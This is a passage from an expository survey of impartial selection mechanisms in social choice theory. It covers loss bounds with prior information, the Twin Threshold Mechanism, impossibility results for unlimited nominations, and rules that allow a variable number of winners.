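A loss of n/2 or n − 2 occurs at profiles that a group may consider very unlikely. Caragiannis, Christodoulou and Protopapas (2021), in *Impartial selection with prior information*, ask how well a deterministic rule can do if its designer knows how likely each profile is. They allow multiple nominations and assume that voters decide independently. They average the loss over the random profiles, so a rule may still do badly at some of them.

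Their three models differ in what the designer knows:

- In the *opinion poll* model, the designer knows the probability that each voter casts each possible ballot. A voter's nominations may depend on one another, for example if the voter always nominates two colleagues together.
- In the *a priori popularity* model, each agent j has a known popularity p_j, and every other agent nominates j with that probability, independently of all other nominations. For a best-paper award, the popularity of a paper might reflect its authors' reputation.
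- In the *uniform* model, all agents are equally popular.

The simplest rule ignores the ballots and gives the prize to the agent with the highest expected score. In the opinion poll model, its expected loss is at most about √(n ln n) + 3. By Hoeffding's inequality, a given agent's score exceeds its expected value by √(n ln n) with probability at most 2/n², so any agent's score is unlikely to do so. For n = 10,000, the bound is about 307 votes. The bound is similar to the worst-case guarantee of the random k-sample mechanism, but it holds only on average and requires knowing the probabilities.

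The bound has the right order even in the uniform model. If a fair coin toss decides each possible nomination, all agents have the same expected score. The preselected winner does no better than this on average, but the highest-scoring agent will be well above it.

*Approval voting with default* does better by using the ballots. It extends plurality with default to multiple nominations. It again compares agents in pairs, ignoring the ballots of both agents and of the default agent, who is the one with the highest expected score. Any other winner must beat the default agent in their comparison, so it has at least as many votes. The rule therefore never does worse than choosing the default agent.

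In the a priori popularity model, the rule's expected loss is at most of order (ln n)². The rule loses more than a vote only when a near-tie at the top lets the default agent win. The more the scores vary, the further the default agent may be behind the tied leaders, but the less likely a near-tie becomes. Caragiannis and colleagues show that this probability falls fast enough to offset the larger loss. They also prove that the loss is at least of order ln n in the uniform model, whichever agent is the default.

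The upper bound describes how the loss grows but is useless for predicting its size, because the proof multiplies (ln n)² by 100 million. The bound therefore exceeds n for any group smaller than about 60 billion.

In the opinion poll model, the advantage over the constant rule can vanish. If every agent in the coin-toss example has a twin nominated by the same people, no agent can beat its own twin, so the default agent always wins and the loss is again of order √(n ln n). Caragiannis and colleagues call this example fragile because it relies on a peculiarity of one rule. Another deterministic rule might do much better.

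Independence between voters matters even more. Caragiannis and colleagues argue that without it the loss can grow in proportion to n, but their example relies on a tie that doesn't always occur. A small change fixes the example. Suppose four agents, a, a′, b and b′, abstain, and one coin toss decides whether all the others nominate both a and a′ or both b and b′. Two agents always tie for the most votes, so the default agent always wins. If the default agent is a, the rule loses n − 4 votes whenever the others nominate b and b′, or about n/2 on average.

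Prior information doesn't help with the multiplicative measure. The two-agent argument behind the ceiling of 1/2 still works if each agent nominates the other with a small probability p. The winner's expected score is then at most p, while the expected top score is 2p − p², nearly twice as much. Even a randomized rule that knows p therefore cannot guarantee more than 1/2.

All these bounds assume the designer's probabilities are right. Caragiannis and colleagues expect the bound for the constant rule to hold even if the probabilities are rough estimates, but think the (ln n)² bound needs much greater accuracy. Cembrano and colleagues note that this approach gives no guarantee when the information is wrong. Their own prediction-based rules give a guarantee even then, but they are randomized.

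## Deterministic rules with small loss, and the limit set by multiple nominations

The random k-sample mechanism keeps its loss to about √n votes by choosing partly at random. Until 2022, the best known deterministic rule for single nominations was majority with default, which can lose about n/2. Cembrano and colleagues then found a deterministic rule with a loss of order √n. They also proved that if agents may abstain or nominate as many others as they like, no impartial deterministic rule has a smaller worst-case loss than a rule that never awards the prize.

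### Lowering the majority threshold

A group that may withhold its prize can use a majority rule without a default agent. With single nominations in a group of n agents, an agent with more than n/2 votes wins, and otherwise nobody does. Only one agent can have that many votes, and agents cannot affect their own scores, so the rule is impartial. When nobody wins, the top score is at most n/2, so the loss is at most 50 votes in a group of 100.

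A lower threshold would leave fewer profiles without a winner, and the top score at those profiles would be smaller. But two agents could then both reach the threshold, and choosing between them would raise the same problem as plurality.

Take nine agents and a threshold of four votes. Ties go to the agent with the higher number.

- 1 and 2 nominate each other
- 3, 4 and 5 nominate 1
- 6, 7 and 8 nominate 2
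- 9 nominates 3

Agents 1 and 2 both have four votes, and agent 2 wins the tie. If agent 1 moves its vote to agent 9, agent 2 drops to three votes and agent 1 wins.

Cembrano and colleagues use diagrams of two rivals to show that striking out the ballot of every agent who reaches the threshold doesn't solve the problem, whether the rule strikes the ballots one at a time or all at once. This repair gives the prize to whoever has the most votes left, provided that they still have at least four, and is meant to stop the rivals' votes for each other from mattering. The table applies the diagrams to the nine agents.

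| Version of the rule | Agent 1 nominates 2 | Agent 1 nominates 9 |
|---|---|---|
| No ballots struck | 2 wins the tie, 4 votes each | 1 wins with 4 |
| Ballots struck one at a time, highest score first | 2 wins with 4, and 1 is left with 3 | 1 wins with 4 |
| Ballots struck all at once | Nobody wins, and both are left with 3 | 1 wins with 4 |

In the second version, the rule strikes agent 2's ballot first because agent 2 wins ties. Agent 1 loses that vote and falls below the threshold. If agent 1 nominates agent 9 instead, agent 2 has only three votes, so the rule doesn't strike its ballot, and its vote for agent 1 counts. Agent 1's vote can thus help agent 1, even though the rule would strike it, because it determines whether agent 2 reaches the threshold and so whether agent 2's vote for agent 1 counts.

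A rule that strikes ballots all at once can fail to be impartial even if an agent needs more votes to win than to have its ballot struck. Suppose an agent now needs five votes to win, while the rule still strikes the ballots of agents with four or more. Agents 3 to 6 nominate agent 1, agents 7 to 9 nominate agent 2, and agents 1 and 2 again nominate each other. Agent 1 has five votes and agent 2 has four, so the rule strikes both their ballots. This leaves agent 1 with four votes and agent 2 with three, and nobody wins. But agent 1 can win by nominating agent 3 instead, because agent 2 then has only three votes and keeps its ballot, which leaves agent 1 with five.

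Striking the ballots one at a time solves this. Agent 1 has the higher score, so the rule strikes its ballot first. Agent 2 then has only three votes and keeps its ballot, and agent 1 wins whether or not it nominated agent 2.

Combining the two repairs gives an impartial rule for any number of agents. The lower threshold is t = ⌊n/3⌋ + 1, which at most two agents can reach, and winning requires t + 1 votes. Suppose agent v has at least t + 1 votes after the deletions, and u is the other agent who might reach t. If v's turn comes first, the rule deletes v's vote before it considers u's score. If u's turn comes first, u must have at least t + 1 votes, so u would still have at least t without v's vote. In both cases, v's vote does not affect whether the rule deletes u's vote.

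This rule loses at most ⌊n/3⌋ + 2 votes, or 35 in a group of 100.

### The Twin Threshold Mechanism

Cembrano and colleagues extend the idea to lower thresholds, which many more agents can reach. Their *Twin Threshold Mechanism* has a threshold t for striking ballots and a higher threshold T for winning.

1. Among the agents whose ballots still count, find the one with the highest current score. Ties go to the agent with the higher number.
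2. If that score is at least t, strike the agent's ballot, take the vote away from its nominee, and return to step 1. The agent can still win.
3. Once every agent whose ballot still counts has fewer than t votes, look at the scores that remain. If the highest is at least T, that agent wins. Otherwise nobody does.

The order depends on current scores, so it can change as the rule strikes ballots. An agent who starts in second place may lose several votes before its turn and fall behind others, or fall below t and keep its ballot.

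A winner has at least T votes at the end, and T is at least t, so the rule must have struck the winner's own ballot. An agent with a chance of winning can therefore influence the result only indirectly, when its vote changes the order before its own turn and thus whose ballots the rule strikes. If T is too close to t, this can happen through a chain of several agents.

Here is an example with 17 agents, t = 3 and T = 5. Four of them have enough votes to matter:

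| Agent | Score | Nominates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |

The other 13 agents cast the remaining votes for these four and receive none. The rule begins with agent 2, who wins the tie with agent 1. Removing agent 2's ballot leaves agent 3 with three votes. After agent 1's turn, agents 3 and 4 are tied, and agent 4 goes first because it has the higher number. Agent 1 loses agent 4's vote and ends with four votes, so nobody wins.

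Suppose agent 1 nominates agent 5 instead of agent 2. Agent 2 then has four votes, so agent 1 goes first. Agents 2 and 3 are tied at four votes, and agent 3 goes next. Striking agent 3's ballot leaves agent 4 with two votes, below the lower threshold, so agent 4's vote for agent 1 still counts and agent 1 wins with five.

| | Agent 1 nominates 2 | Agent 1 nominates 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Order in which ballots are struck | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 1, 3, 2 |
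| Agent 4's vote for agent 1 | Struck | Counts |
| Agent 1's final score | 4 | 5 |
| Result | Nobody wins | Agent 1 wins |

### Why a wide enough gap makes the rule impartial

The chain in this example requires many votes. Agent 1 can win only with at least T votes. Its vote for agent 2 matters only if agent 2's turn comes first, so agent 2 also needs at least T votes. A change in agent 2's turn can affect agent 3 only if their scores are close, and the same is true of agents 3 and 4. The chain has to continue down to an agent who has t votes in one case and t − 1 in the other, so it needs an agent at each level from T down to t, besides the agent trying to manipulate the result.

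An agent could shorten the chain by falling several levels at once, but this requires several other agents with many votes. An agent's score falls only when the rule removes its supporters' ballots, and those supporters must have had high enough scores to come before the agent. Cembrano and colleagues prove a lemma that counts these supporters level by level.

If each agent casts at most one vote, there are at most n votes in total. The mechanism is impartial if

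T + [T + (T − 1) + … + t] > n + 2.

The first T is for the agent who might manipulate the result, and the numbers in brackets are for the rest of the chain. Together they sum to (T² + 3T − t² + t)/2. In the example with 17 agents, the left side is 5 + 5 + 4 + 3 = 17 and the right side is 19, so the condition fails.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The plain majority rule for 100 agents is the case T = t = 51, where both sides equal 102. The condition therefore fails, but the rule is still impartial.

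### A group of one hundred

For 100 agents with one vote each, take t = 10 and T = 16. The left side of the condition is

16 + (16 + 15 + 14 + 13 + 12 + 11 + 10) = 107,

which is greater than 102, so the mechanism is impartial.

An agent needs at least 10 votes to have its ballot struck, and there are only 100 votes, so the rule strikes at most 10 ballots. If the most popular agent's own ballot is struck, that agent loses at most nine votes, because it didn't vote for itself. If nobody wins, it has at most 15 votes left, so it started with at most 24. If the most popular agent's ballot isn't struck, that agent has at most nine votes left and has lost at most 10, so it started with at most 19. The loss when nobody wins is therefore at most 24.

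When somebody wins, the loss is at most nine votes, because the winner has at least as many votes left as the most popular agent. The group therefore always awards the prize when an agent has 25 or more votes, and that agent wins if everyone else is at least 10 votes behind.

A group that must award the prize can still use the mechanism if, as in majority with default, it fixes a default agent in advance, ignores that agent's ballot, and gives that agent the prize when the mechanism chooses nobody. The ignored ballot might have been a vote for the leader, so the largest possible loss rises from 24 to 25.

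The same calculation works for any thresholds that meet the condition. With single nominations, the loss is at most

T + ⌊n/t⌋ − 2.

With a lower t, more agents can reach the threshold, so the rule may strike more ballots and the second term rises. Raising t requires a higher T to keep the rule impartial. The condition holds when T² − t² is a little more than 2n, so both thresholds can be of order √n. The number of struck ballots is then also of order √n. Cembrano and colleagues show that suitable thresholds keep the loss to at most √(8n) for every n, which is less than n/2 in groups of more than 32.

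| Rule for single nominations | Largest loss, n = 100 | Largest loss, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, or nobody | 50 | 5,000 |
| Thresholds of ⌊n/3⌋ + 1 and ⌊n/3⌋ + 2 | at most 35 | at most 3,335 |
| Twin Threshold Mechanism | at most 24 (t = 10, T = 16) | at most 264 (t = 122, T = 185) |

For 10,000 agents, the random k-sample mechanism guarantees an expected loss of at most 279 votes, but the loss from an unlucky draw can be far larger. The Twin Threshold Mechanism's loss never exceeds 264 votes. It is less private, however, because whoever runs it must know who cast each vote to strike the right ballots.

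### A few nominations each

If each of the n agents may nominate up to k others, there can be kn votes, so the threshold must be more than kn/2 to ensure that only one agent can qualify. The simple threshold rule is therefore useless even for k = 2, because the threshold would be more than n and no agent can get that many votes.

The Twin Threshold Mechanism's loss stays small relative to n when k, the limit on each agent's nominations, is small compared with n. Cembrano and colleagues prove that the loss is of order √(kn). They state the result for k of order n^κ, with κ between 0 and 1, which gives a loss of order n^((1 + κ)/2). If k is fixed, for example at three or ten, the loss is again of order √n. If each agent may nominate about √n others, the loss is of order n^(3/4), which still becomes small relative to n as n grows.

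When k is proportional to n, the bound is of order n, so it doesn't improve on the trivial rule that never awards the prize, which loses at most n − 1 votes. Better thresholds can't help, because the trivial rule has the smallest possible loss in this setting.

### Four agents with unlimited nominations

*Impartial Selection with Additive Approximation Guarantees* gives the first lower bound for this setting, which applies to deterministic rules that always pick a winner. The proof uses four agents who may nominate any number of others or abstain, and aims to find a profile where one agent has three votes and the winner has none.

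Suppose a rule never makes that choice. When everybody abstains, somebody wins, say agent 1. Now let exactly one of agents 2, 3 and 4 vote, nominating the other two of those three. This gives three profiles, one for each possible voter. In each profile, the voter still loses, because the voter lost when everybody abstained.

Agent 1 wins at one of these profiles, say the one where agent 3 nominates 2 and 4. If agent 1 also nominates 2 and 4, agent 1 still wins, with no votes, while agents 2 and 4 have two each. If agent 2 then nominates 4, agent 2 still loses, and agent 4 has three votes. Agents 1 and 3 have none, so agent 4 must win. If agent 4 nominates 2 instead, agent 2 must win for the same reason. But if agents 2 and 4 nominate each other, impartiality requires both to win, which is impossible.

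**Agent 1 loses at all three profiles, and two of them have the same winner.** Say agent 4 wins both when only agent 2 votes and when only agent 3 votes. When only agent 4 votes, the winner is agent 2 or agent 3. Suppose it is agent 2. Start from the profile where only agent 2 votes, and let agent 4 also nominate 2 and 3. Agent 4 still wins. Then start from the profile where only agent 4 votes, and let agent 2 also nominate 3 and 4. Agent 2 still wins. Both changes produce the same profile, which would then have two winners. If agent 3 wins when only agent 4 votes, the same argument works with agent 3 in place of agent 2.

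Agent 1 loses in all three profiles, and each has a different winner. One possibility is that agent 3 wins when only agent 2 votes, agent 4 wins when only agent 3 votes, and agent 2 wins when only agent 4 votes. If agent 4 adds its votes to agent 3's, agent 4 still wins. Agent 2 therefore loses, and it still loses after adding its own votes, at which point agents 2, 3 and 4 all nominate one another. The same argument from the other two profiles shows that agents 3 and 4 also lose in this final profile, so agent 1 wins it. Agent 1 still wins if it then nominates agent 2, which gives agent 2 three votes while agent 1 has none. The other possible arrangement of winners leads to the same result.

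All three cases end in a contradiction, so every such rule loses at least three votes at some profile. The abstract of an earlier version of the paper gives the lower bound as 2 and the journal version gives it as 3, but the theorem is the same in both. It rules out a worst-case loss of 2 or less, and since a deterministic rule's loss is a whole number, the worst-case loss must be at least 3.

With four agents, a loss of three votes is n − 1, the largest loss any rule can have. The result left open whether larger groups could also be forced to lose n − 1 votes or only three, and whether withholding the prize would help. Withholding it from an agent with three votes also loses three votes, however.

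### Weak unanimity

Cembrano and colleagues settled both questions with a much weaker condition than the two in Holzman and Moulin's unanimity theorem. A rule is *weakly unanimous* if it chooses an agent with at least one vote whenever some agent has all n − 1 possible votes. It need not choose the agent with n − 1 votes, and if no agent has that many, it may choose anyone or nobody.

With single nominations, a dictatorship is impartial and meets this condition, since the dictator's nominee always has a vote. If agents may nominate any number of others, including none, no impartial deterministic rule meets it. Every such rule has a profile at which one agent gets a vote from every other agent, but the prize goes to nobody or to an agent with no votes, so the loss is n − 1.

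Cembrano and colleagues prove this with profiles based on *ordered partitions*, which are rankings of the agents that allow ties. Like Holzman and Moulin, they first turn the rule into a lottery that treats all agents alike. They then count the ordered partitions of each kind and use an argument similar to Farkas' lemma, a standard test of whether a system of linear inequalities has a solution.

For deterministic rules, profiles of this kind also allow a shorter proof without averaging. Given a ranking with ties, let every agent nominate everyone ranked above or level with it. Suppose a rule is impartial and weakly unanimous.

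1. Any agent in first place, alone or tied, has n − 1 votes. The rule must therefore choose somebody with a vote. An agent alone in last place has no votes, so it cannot win.
2. Suppose the winner, i, is tied with others. If i withdraws its votes for them, the new profile belongs to the ranking in which i is alone, just above the agents it was tied with. Only i's ballot has changed, so i still wins.
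3. Suppose instead that i is alone. By step 1, i isn't in last place, so there is a group just below. If i adds votes for everyone in that group, the new profile belongs to the ranking in which i is tied with them. Again i still wins.
4. Steps 2 and 3 undo each other, so they divide all the rankings into pairs. The number of rankings must be even.
5. But the number of rankings is odd. Turning a ranking upside down pairs it with a different one, except when all the agents are tied.

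No rule can meet both conditions, as a case with two agents shows. If only agent 2 votes, agent 1 ranks first and must win. If only agent 1 votes, agent 2 must win. In either case, the winner can create a tie by voting for the other agent. Under an impartial rule, that vote cannot change whether the voter wins. Both agents would therefore have to win the tie, but the rule can select only one.

### If nobody may abstain

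This proof depends on abstentions, because an agent alone in first place nominates nobody. If every agent must nominate at least one other, selecting a dictator's nominee reduces the largest loss to n − 2, since the nominee always has at least one vote. If the dictator nominates several agents, the rule can choose the lowest-numbered one. Cembrano and colleagues prove that no impartial deterministic rule does better.

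This bound follows from the previous one by adding an agent. Any impartial rule for n agents who must all vote can be used to choose among n − 1 agents who may abstain. The added agent nominates everybody, and each abstention becomes a vote for the added agent. If the added agent wins, the smaller group awards no prize.

The resulting rule for n − 1 agents is impartial, so it cannot be weakly unanimous. At some profile, one of these agents has the votes of the other n − 2, but the rule chooses nobody or an agent without votes. In the larger group, the additional agent also votes for this leader, who then has n − 1 votes. If one of the original agents wins, it can have no vote except the additional agent's. If the additional agent wins, its only possible vote is from the leader, because everyone else nominates the leader and so doesn't abstain. The winner has at most one vote in either case,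 so the loss is at least n − 2.

### What the limit depends on

The bounds of n − 1 and n − 2 show that a worst-case measure cannot distinguish good deterministic rules from bad ones when nominations are unlimited, because a rule that ignores the ballots scores the same as any more careful rule. Randomized rules do better. The simple k-sample mechanism keeps the expected loss to order n^(2/3) (ln n)^(1/3).

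In the profiles used in the short proof, at least one of any two agents nominates the other, so the average agent nominates at least half of the rest of the group. Few members of a large academy would nominate so many people. If the academy allows each member only three or four names, the impossibility proof no longer applies, and the Twin Threshold Mechanism has a loss of order √n. Limiting nominations restricts what voters can express, but it allows a useful deterministic guarantee.

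With single nominations, the best deterministic rule is still unknown. For rules that always pick a winner, Holzman and Moulin's theorem implies a loss of at least 2. The Twin Threshold Mechanism with a default agent loses at most √(8n) + 1, which is about 284 for a group of n = 10,000.

No later result has closed this gap. *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection* restated the order √n bound for deterministic rules in 2023, and in October 2025 Cembrano and colleagues still cited the 2022 mechanism for the improved deterministic guarantee. It is therefore still unknown whether a deterministic rule for single nominations can limit the loss to a fixed number of votes or whether the loss must grow with the group.

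## Letting the number of winners vary

The limits described so far apply to groups that give at most one prize, but many groups can vary the number of winners. Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2023), in *Optimal Impartial Correspondences*, point out that academic conferences rarely decide in advance exactly how many papers to accept, that the Fields Medal goes to two, three or four mathematicians every four years, and that a company can make almost any number of people vice president. Such groups can do better than those limited to one winner, but only if the number stays flexible. Under a deterministic rule, a larger fixed number is no better than one.

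### Why a larger fixed number does not help

Suppose the group must choose exactly k of its n agents, where k is less than n. The multiplicative guarantee now compares the winners' combined score with that of the k most popular agents. Alon and colleagues proved that if agents may abstain, no impartial deterministic rule has a guarantee above 0 for any such k.

The result is most surprising when k = n − 1, where the rule names a single loser. To have a positive guarantee, it would only have to avoid rejecting an agent who has all the votes. Alon and colleagues compare this to the television show *Survivor*, whose contestants vote to eliminate one of the group. In their variation, contestants vote for somebody they trust, or for nobody. If the rule never eliminates the only person with any votes, some contestant can sometimes survive by lying.

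Assume that a rule has a positive guarantee. When everybody abstains, at least one agent loses, and we call that agent n. To prove the result, we count how often each agent wins across the 2^(n−1) profiles where agent n abstains and each of the others either nominates agent n or abstains.

- Agent n loses when everybody abstains. At every other profile agent n has all the votes, so the rule must choose agent n. That makes 2^(n−1) − 1 wins, an odd number.
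- For any other agent i, the profiles form pairs that differ only in i's ballot. By impartiality, i wins at both profiles in a pair or at neither, so i has an even number of wins.

The total number of wins is therefore odd. But the rule selects k winners at each of 2^(n−1) profiles, so the total must be k × 2^(n−1), which is even. With three agents and two winners, for example, the four profiles have eight wins between them. Agent 3 has three of these, which leaves five for agents 1 and 2. This is impossible because agents 1 and 2 must each have an even number of wins.

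Randomized rules can work well even when the number of winners is fixed. Alon and colleagues divide the group at random into about k^(1/3) parts and choose the agents in each part who have the most votes from the other parts. The guarantee approaches 1 as k grows. A deterministic rule might avoid the impossibility result if it can sometimes name fewer than k winners, because the total in the proof then no longer has to be even.

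### Plurality with runners-up

An impartial rule consists of a yes-or-no test for each agent. With a single prize, exactly one agent must pass. If several agents may win, only at least one must pass, so each agent can be tested on whether it would have the highest score, alone or tied, if its own ballot didn't count. An agent with the highest score always passes, because removing its ballot leaves its own score unchanged and cannot raise anyone else's.

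In the single-nomination setting, this test gives the rule that Tamura and Ohseto call *plurality with runners-up*. They define it in terms of the scores:

1. Every agent with the highest score wins.
2. If there is a sole leader who is exactly one vote ahead of the next-highest score, every agent with that next-highest score who nominated the leader wins too.

Tamura uses the equivalence of the two descriptions to give a short proof that the rule is impartial. The second clause covers the only agents behind the leader who could have tied for first place by changing their own vote. Since they already have a prize, they have no reason to do so.

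The table shows the rule applied to the five-agent example, where agents 1 and 4 nominate agent 2, agents 2 and 3 nominate agent 1, and agent 5 nominates agent 3.

| Ballots | Scores of agents 1 to 5 | Winners with runners-up |
|---|---|---|
| Honest votes | 2, 2, 1, 0, 0 | 1 and 2 |
| Agent 1 switches to 4 | 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Agents 1 and 2 both switch to 4 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 0 | 1, 2 and 4 |

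Agents 1 and 2 win whether or not agent 1 switches. The switch helps agent 3, which is then one vote behind the leader it nominated. Agent 4 also has one vote after the switch, but it gets nothing because it nominated agent 2 instead of the leader.

The rule also satisfies both unanimity conditions that no impartial rule for a single prize can satisfy together. An agent whom all the others nominate has n − 1 votes, and the only other agent with any votes has one. With four or more agents, the favourite leads by at least two votes and so wins alone. With three, the favourite's nominee wins as well. No one can win without votes. If the highest score is at least 2, every winner has at least one vote. If it is 1, each of the n agents must have exactly one of the n votes.

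### The most selective rule of its kind

Giving everybody a prize is impartial too, so a group needs some reason to prefer one impartial rule to another. Tamura argues that too many winners would damage the prestige of the prize, and looks for the rule that chooses the fewest winners while meeting four conditions. The first two are impartiality and symmetry between agents. The third is a weak form of anonymity, under which two agents can swap nominations without affecting whether any third agent wins. The fourth is a form of monotonicity, which requires that if each agent in a set of winners receives one more vote, all of them still win.

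Tamura proved that any rule that meets these conditions and always names at least one winner must choose at least the agents that plurality with runners-up chooses.

The proof begins with the agents who have the highest score. Suppose first that everybody receives one vote. By anonymity, the other agents can exchange nominations until the nominations form a single circle, without affecting whether agent i wins. In a circle, by symmetry, either everybody wins or nobody does. At least one agent must win, so everybody does, including i.

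If the highest score is 2 or more, we can take one vote from each top scorer and give these votes to agents who have none. The same agents still have the highest score, but it is one vote lower. If they win at this new profile, monotonicity implies that they also win when they get their votes back. Repeating this step extends the result from a highest score of 1 to any higher one.

The remaining case is a runner-up one vote behind the sole leader, whom it nominated. If it instead nominated somebody with no votes, it would tie for the highest score and win. By impartiality, it must also win with its original ballot.

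Ordinary plurality, with prizes for all tied leaders, chooses fewer agents and meets every condition except impartiality. Adding impartiality to Tamura's other three conditions therefore requires the extra winners.

### How few winners are enough

Plurality with runners-up can produce many winners. If everybody receives one vote, everybody wins. Tamura and Ohseto describe a version that never has more than two winners, but it treats candidates unequally because it breaks ties by a fixed order of the agents. An agent wins if it would come first, after tie-breaking, without its own ballot. If ties go to the lower number, agents 1 and 2 both win with honest votes in the example above. If agent 1 switches its vote to agent 4, only agent 1 wins.

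There are at most two winners. When the agents are ranked by score and then by the tie-breaking order, the first agent always wins. Any other winner must move ahead of everyone above it when its own ballot is removed, so it must have nominated all of them. Each agent makes only one nomination, so only the agent in second place can have done this.

Cembrano and colleagues extended this rule to groups where each agent may nominate up to d others. By the same argument, the extended rule selects at most d + 1 winners, each within one vote of the highest score. A group that allows three nominations each needs at most four prizes, however many members it has. When nominations are unlimited, a refined version of the rule selects at most n − 1 of the n agents.

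Nobody can remove the remaining gap of one vote. Cembrano and colleagues proved that in a group of three or more, no impartial rule can always choose somebody and choose only agents with the highest score, even if it may name any number of winners. The same argument applies as for plurality. When everyone has received one vote, each agent could make somebody else the sole leader by moving its own vote, so impartiality means that nobody can win.

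When nominations are unlimited but prizes are not, the winners may be further behind. With at most k winners, where k is at least 2, Cembrano and colleagues can keep all of them within

⌊(n − 2)/(k − 1)⌋ + 1

votes of the highest score. In a group of 100, five prizes keep every winner within 25 votes of the leader, and eleven prizes within 10. With only two prizes the bound is 99 votes, which is no guarantee at all. Even so, five prizes are a great improvement on one, since a deterministic rule that names a single winner can always lose 99 votes in this setting.

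The rule behind this bound discards some votes before counting. It arranges the agents in the tie-breaking order and removes each agent's nominations of the r agents just ahead of it, where r = ⌊(n − 2)/(k − 1)⌋. No one loses more than r votes. Winners still have to nominate every agent ranked above them, but their nominations of agents just ahead of them in the order no longer count. Winners with the same remaining score must therefore be more than r places apart, so there are at most k winners. It is unknown whether another rule can do better with the same number of prizes.

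A shortage of prizes can also produce results that look unfair. Suppose three agents each nominate the other two, everyone else abstains, and there are two prizes. At least one of the three gets nothing. If that agent withdraws both its nominations, it still has two votes, while the other two have one each. By impartiality it still gets nothing, so any prize awarded goes to someone with fewer votes.

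### Up to two winners, from two directions

Alon and colleagues had already noticed that their theorem does not hold when the number of winners can vary. Their *edge scan* arranges the agents in a fixed line and goes from left to right until it finds one who has nominated somebody further right. It chooses that nominee, or the nearest one if there are several. It then does the same from right to left. If a scan finds no vote in its direction, it chooses the last agent it reaches. Each scan reads an agent's ballot only after that agent can no longer be chosen, so the rule is impartial. Every vote points left or right, so if anybody has a vote, at least one winner does. The guarantee is therefore positive, but it may be tiny in a large group.

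Bjelde, Fischer and Klimm (2017), in *Impartial Selection and the Power of Up to Two Choices*, raised the guarantee to 1/2 by running the permutation mechanism in both directions along a fixed line of agents instead of a random queue. One run goes from left to right and the other from right to left, and each chooses one agent. Since no agent can affect its own result in either run, the combined rule is impartial.

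In the five-agent example, with the agents in numerical order, the left-to-right run chooses agent 2 and the right-to-left run chooses agent 1. If agent 1 switches its vote to agent 4, the left-to-right run chooses agent 4 instead, but the right-to-left run still chooses agent 1.

The proof of the guarantee relies on the fact that the permutation mechanism's winner has at least as many votes from its left, meaning from agents earlier in the queue, as any other agent has from its own left. Let v be an agent with the highest score, Δ. The first winner has at least as many votes from its left as v has from its left, and the second has at least as many from its right as v has from its right. Together the winners have at least Δ votes, even if both runs choose the same agent, because votes from the left and right do not overlap. The two most popular agents have at most 2Δ votes between them, so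 the guarantee is at least 1/2.

A fixed order does not work for a single run, because all of v's supporters may be on the wrong side of v. With two runs, each supporter is on the right side in one of them.

No impartial deterministic rule for up to two winners has a better guarantee. Suppose three agents nominate each other in a circle and everybody else abstains. One of the three must lose. If that agent withdraws its vote, it and one other agent have one vote each. Because the rule is impartial, the agent still loses, so the winners have at most one of the two votes.

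The guarantee covers the winners' combined score, so the agent with the most votes may not win. For example, suppose eleven agents stand in a line with agent v in the middle. The first agent, the last agent and v abstain, and the other eight all nominate v. The four voters to the left of v also nominate the last agent, and the four to the right also nominate the first. The first and last agents win with four votes each, while v has eight votes and does not win.

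The group can use a prediction to choose the order. Cembrano and colleagues showed in 2025 that it should put the two agents it expects to be most popular at opposite ends of the line. Each of them then has all its supporters ahead of it in one of the two runs, so the winners have at least as many votes as the predicted pair. If the prediction is right, the rule achieves the full combined score of the top two. If it is wrong, the guarantee is still 1/2, because the proof above works for any order that doesn't depend on the ballots.

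Letting the number of winners vary can also help randomized rules. Bjelde and colleagues found that running the mechanism in both directions along a random line guarantees 2/3 of the top two agents' combined score, and that no rule for up to two winners can guarantee more than 3/4. If the rule must always name exactly two, the best known guarantee is 7/12 and the ceiling is 2/3. In a group of three, the best rules reach both ceilings, so being allowed to name only one winner raises the best possible guarantee from 2/3 to 3/4. But when there is a single prize, being allowed to withhold it doesn't raise the ceiling of 1/2.

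### More prizes, points and budgets

The two-way method does not extend in any obvious way to three or more winners. A group with k prizes can still use it to choose two agents, but the guarantee falls to 1/k. Bjelde and colleagues proved an upper bound of (k − 1)/k, so the gap between the guarantee and the bound is wide when k is large.

*Deterministic Impartial Selection with Weights* (Cembrano, Griesbach and Stahlberg, 2023) improved the guarantee for groups with many prizes. Its rule also allows votes of different weights, such as the points that reviewers give to papers. With n agents and up to k winners, where k is even and at least 2√n, the rule guarantees 1/⌈2n/k⌉ of the best possible total. For 100 agents and up to 50 winners, this is 1/4, compared with 1/50 from the two-way method.

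Their rule forms k small groups of candidates, with each agent in two of them, and agents outside a group decide which of its members to choose. Any two agents share at most one group, so if a vote doesn't count in one of its recipient's groups because the voter is also a candidate there, it still counts in the other. An agent can win in both of its groups, in which case the rule names fewer than k winners.

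Sometimes the limit is on a shared resource rather than the number of winners. Researchers who review one another's requests for telescope time, for example, may need different numbers of hours, and the accepted requests must fit into the hours available. Cembrano, Klimm and Merino (2024), in *Impartial Selection Under Combinatorial Constraints*, study any restriction under which a permitted set of winners stays permitted when somebody drops out. They show that a randomized rule can always secure 1/4 of the best permitted total. The rule extends Alon and colleagues' random division into voters and candidates, which has the same guarantee for a single prize.

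A simpler approach in peer review is to judge each agent separately and let the number of winners vary somewhat. In *PeerNomination* (Mattei, Turrini and Zhydkov, 2020), each agent ranks m others. If the group wants about k winners out of n, each reviewer's top km/n choices count as nominations, and an agent wins if at least half of its reviewers nominate it. The rule is designed to select k winners on average, and it comes close if the reviews are accurate.

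### When only one person can have the prize

None of these methods can choose a single pope or head of department. Drawing lots among the winners would produce a single choice, but it brings back the incentive to misreport. In the five-agent example, plurality with runners-up selects two winners if agent 1 nominates agent 2, and three if it nominates agent 4. With a fair draw, agent 1's chance of being chosen is 1/2 in the first case and 1/3 in the second. If agent 1 thinks agent 4 is best, it can still improve its own chance by nominating agent 2 instead.

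To keep the draw impartial, a winner's chance must not depend on how many other winners there are. In the version with at most two winners, each can have a fixed chance of 1/2. But when there is only one, the other half of the probability has to go to someone else or to no one, so even a unanimous favourite wins only half the time. The lottery in *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection* reduces the risk that the best candidate loses but doesn't remove it.

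The same difficulty arises if the winners share a sum of money. With 60,000 euros to divide equally, agent 1 would get 30,000 by nominating agent 2 and 20,000 by nominating agent 4. A sponsor can avoid this by paying every winner the full amount, but then needs enough money for the largest possible number of winners. That number is the size of the whole group under plurality with runners-up and two under the version with a fixed tie-breaking order.

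## What impartiality does not protect against

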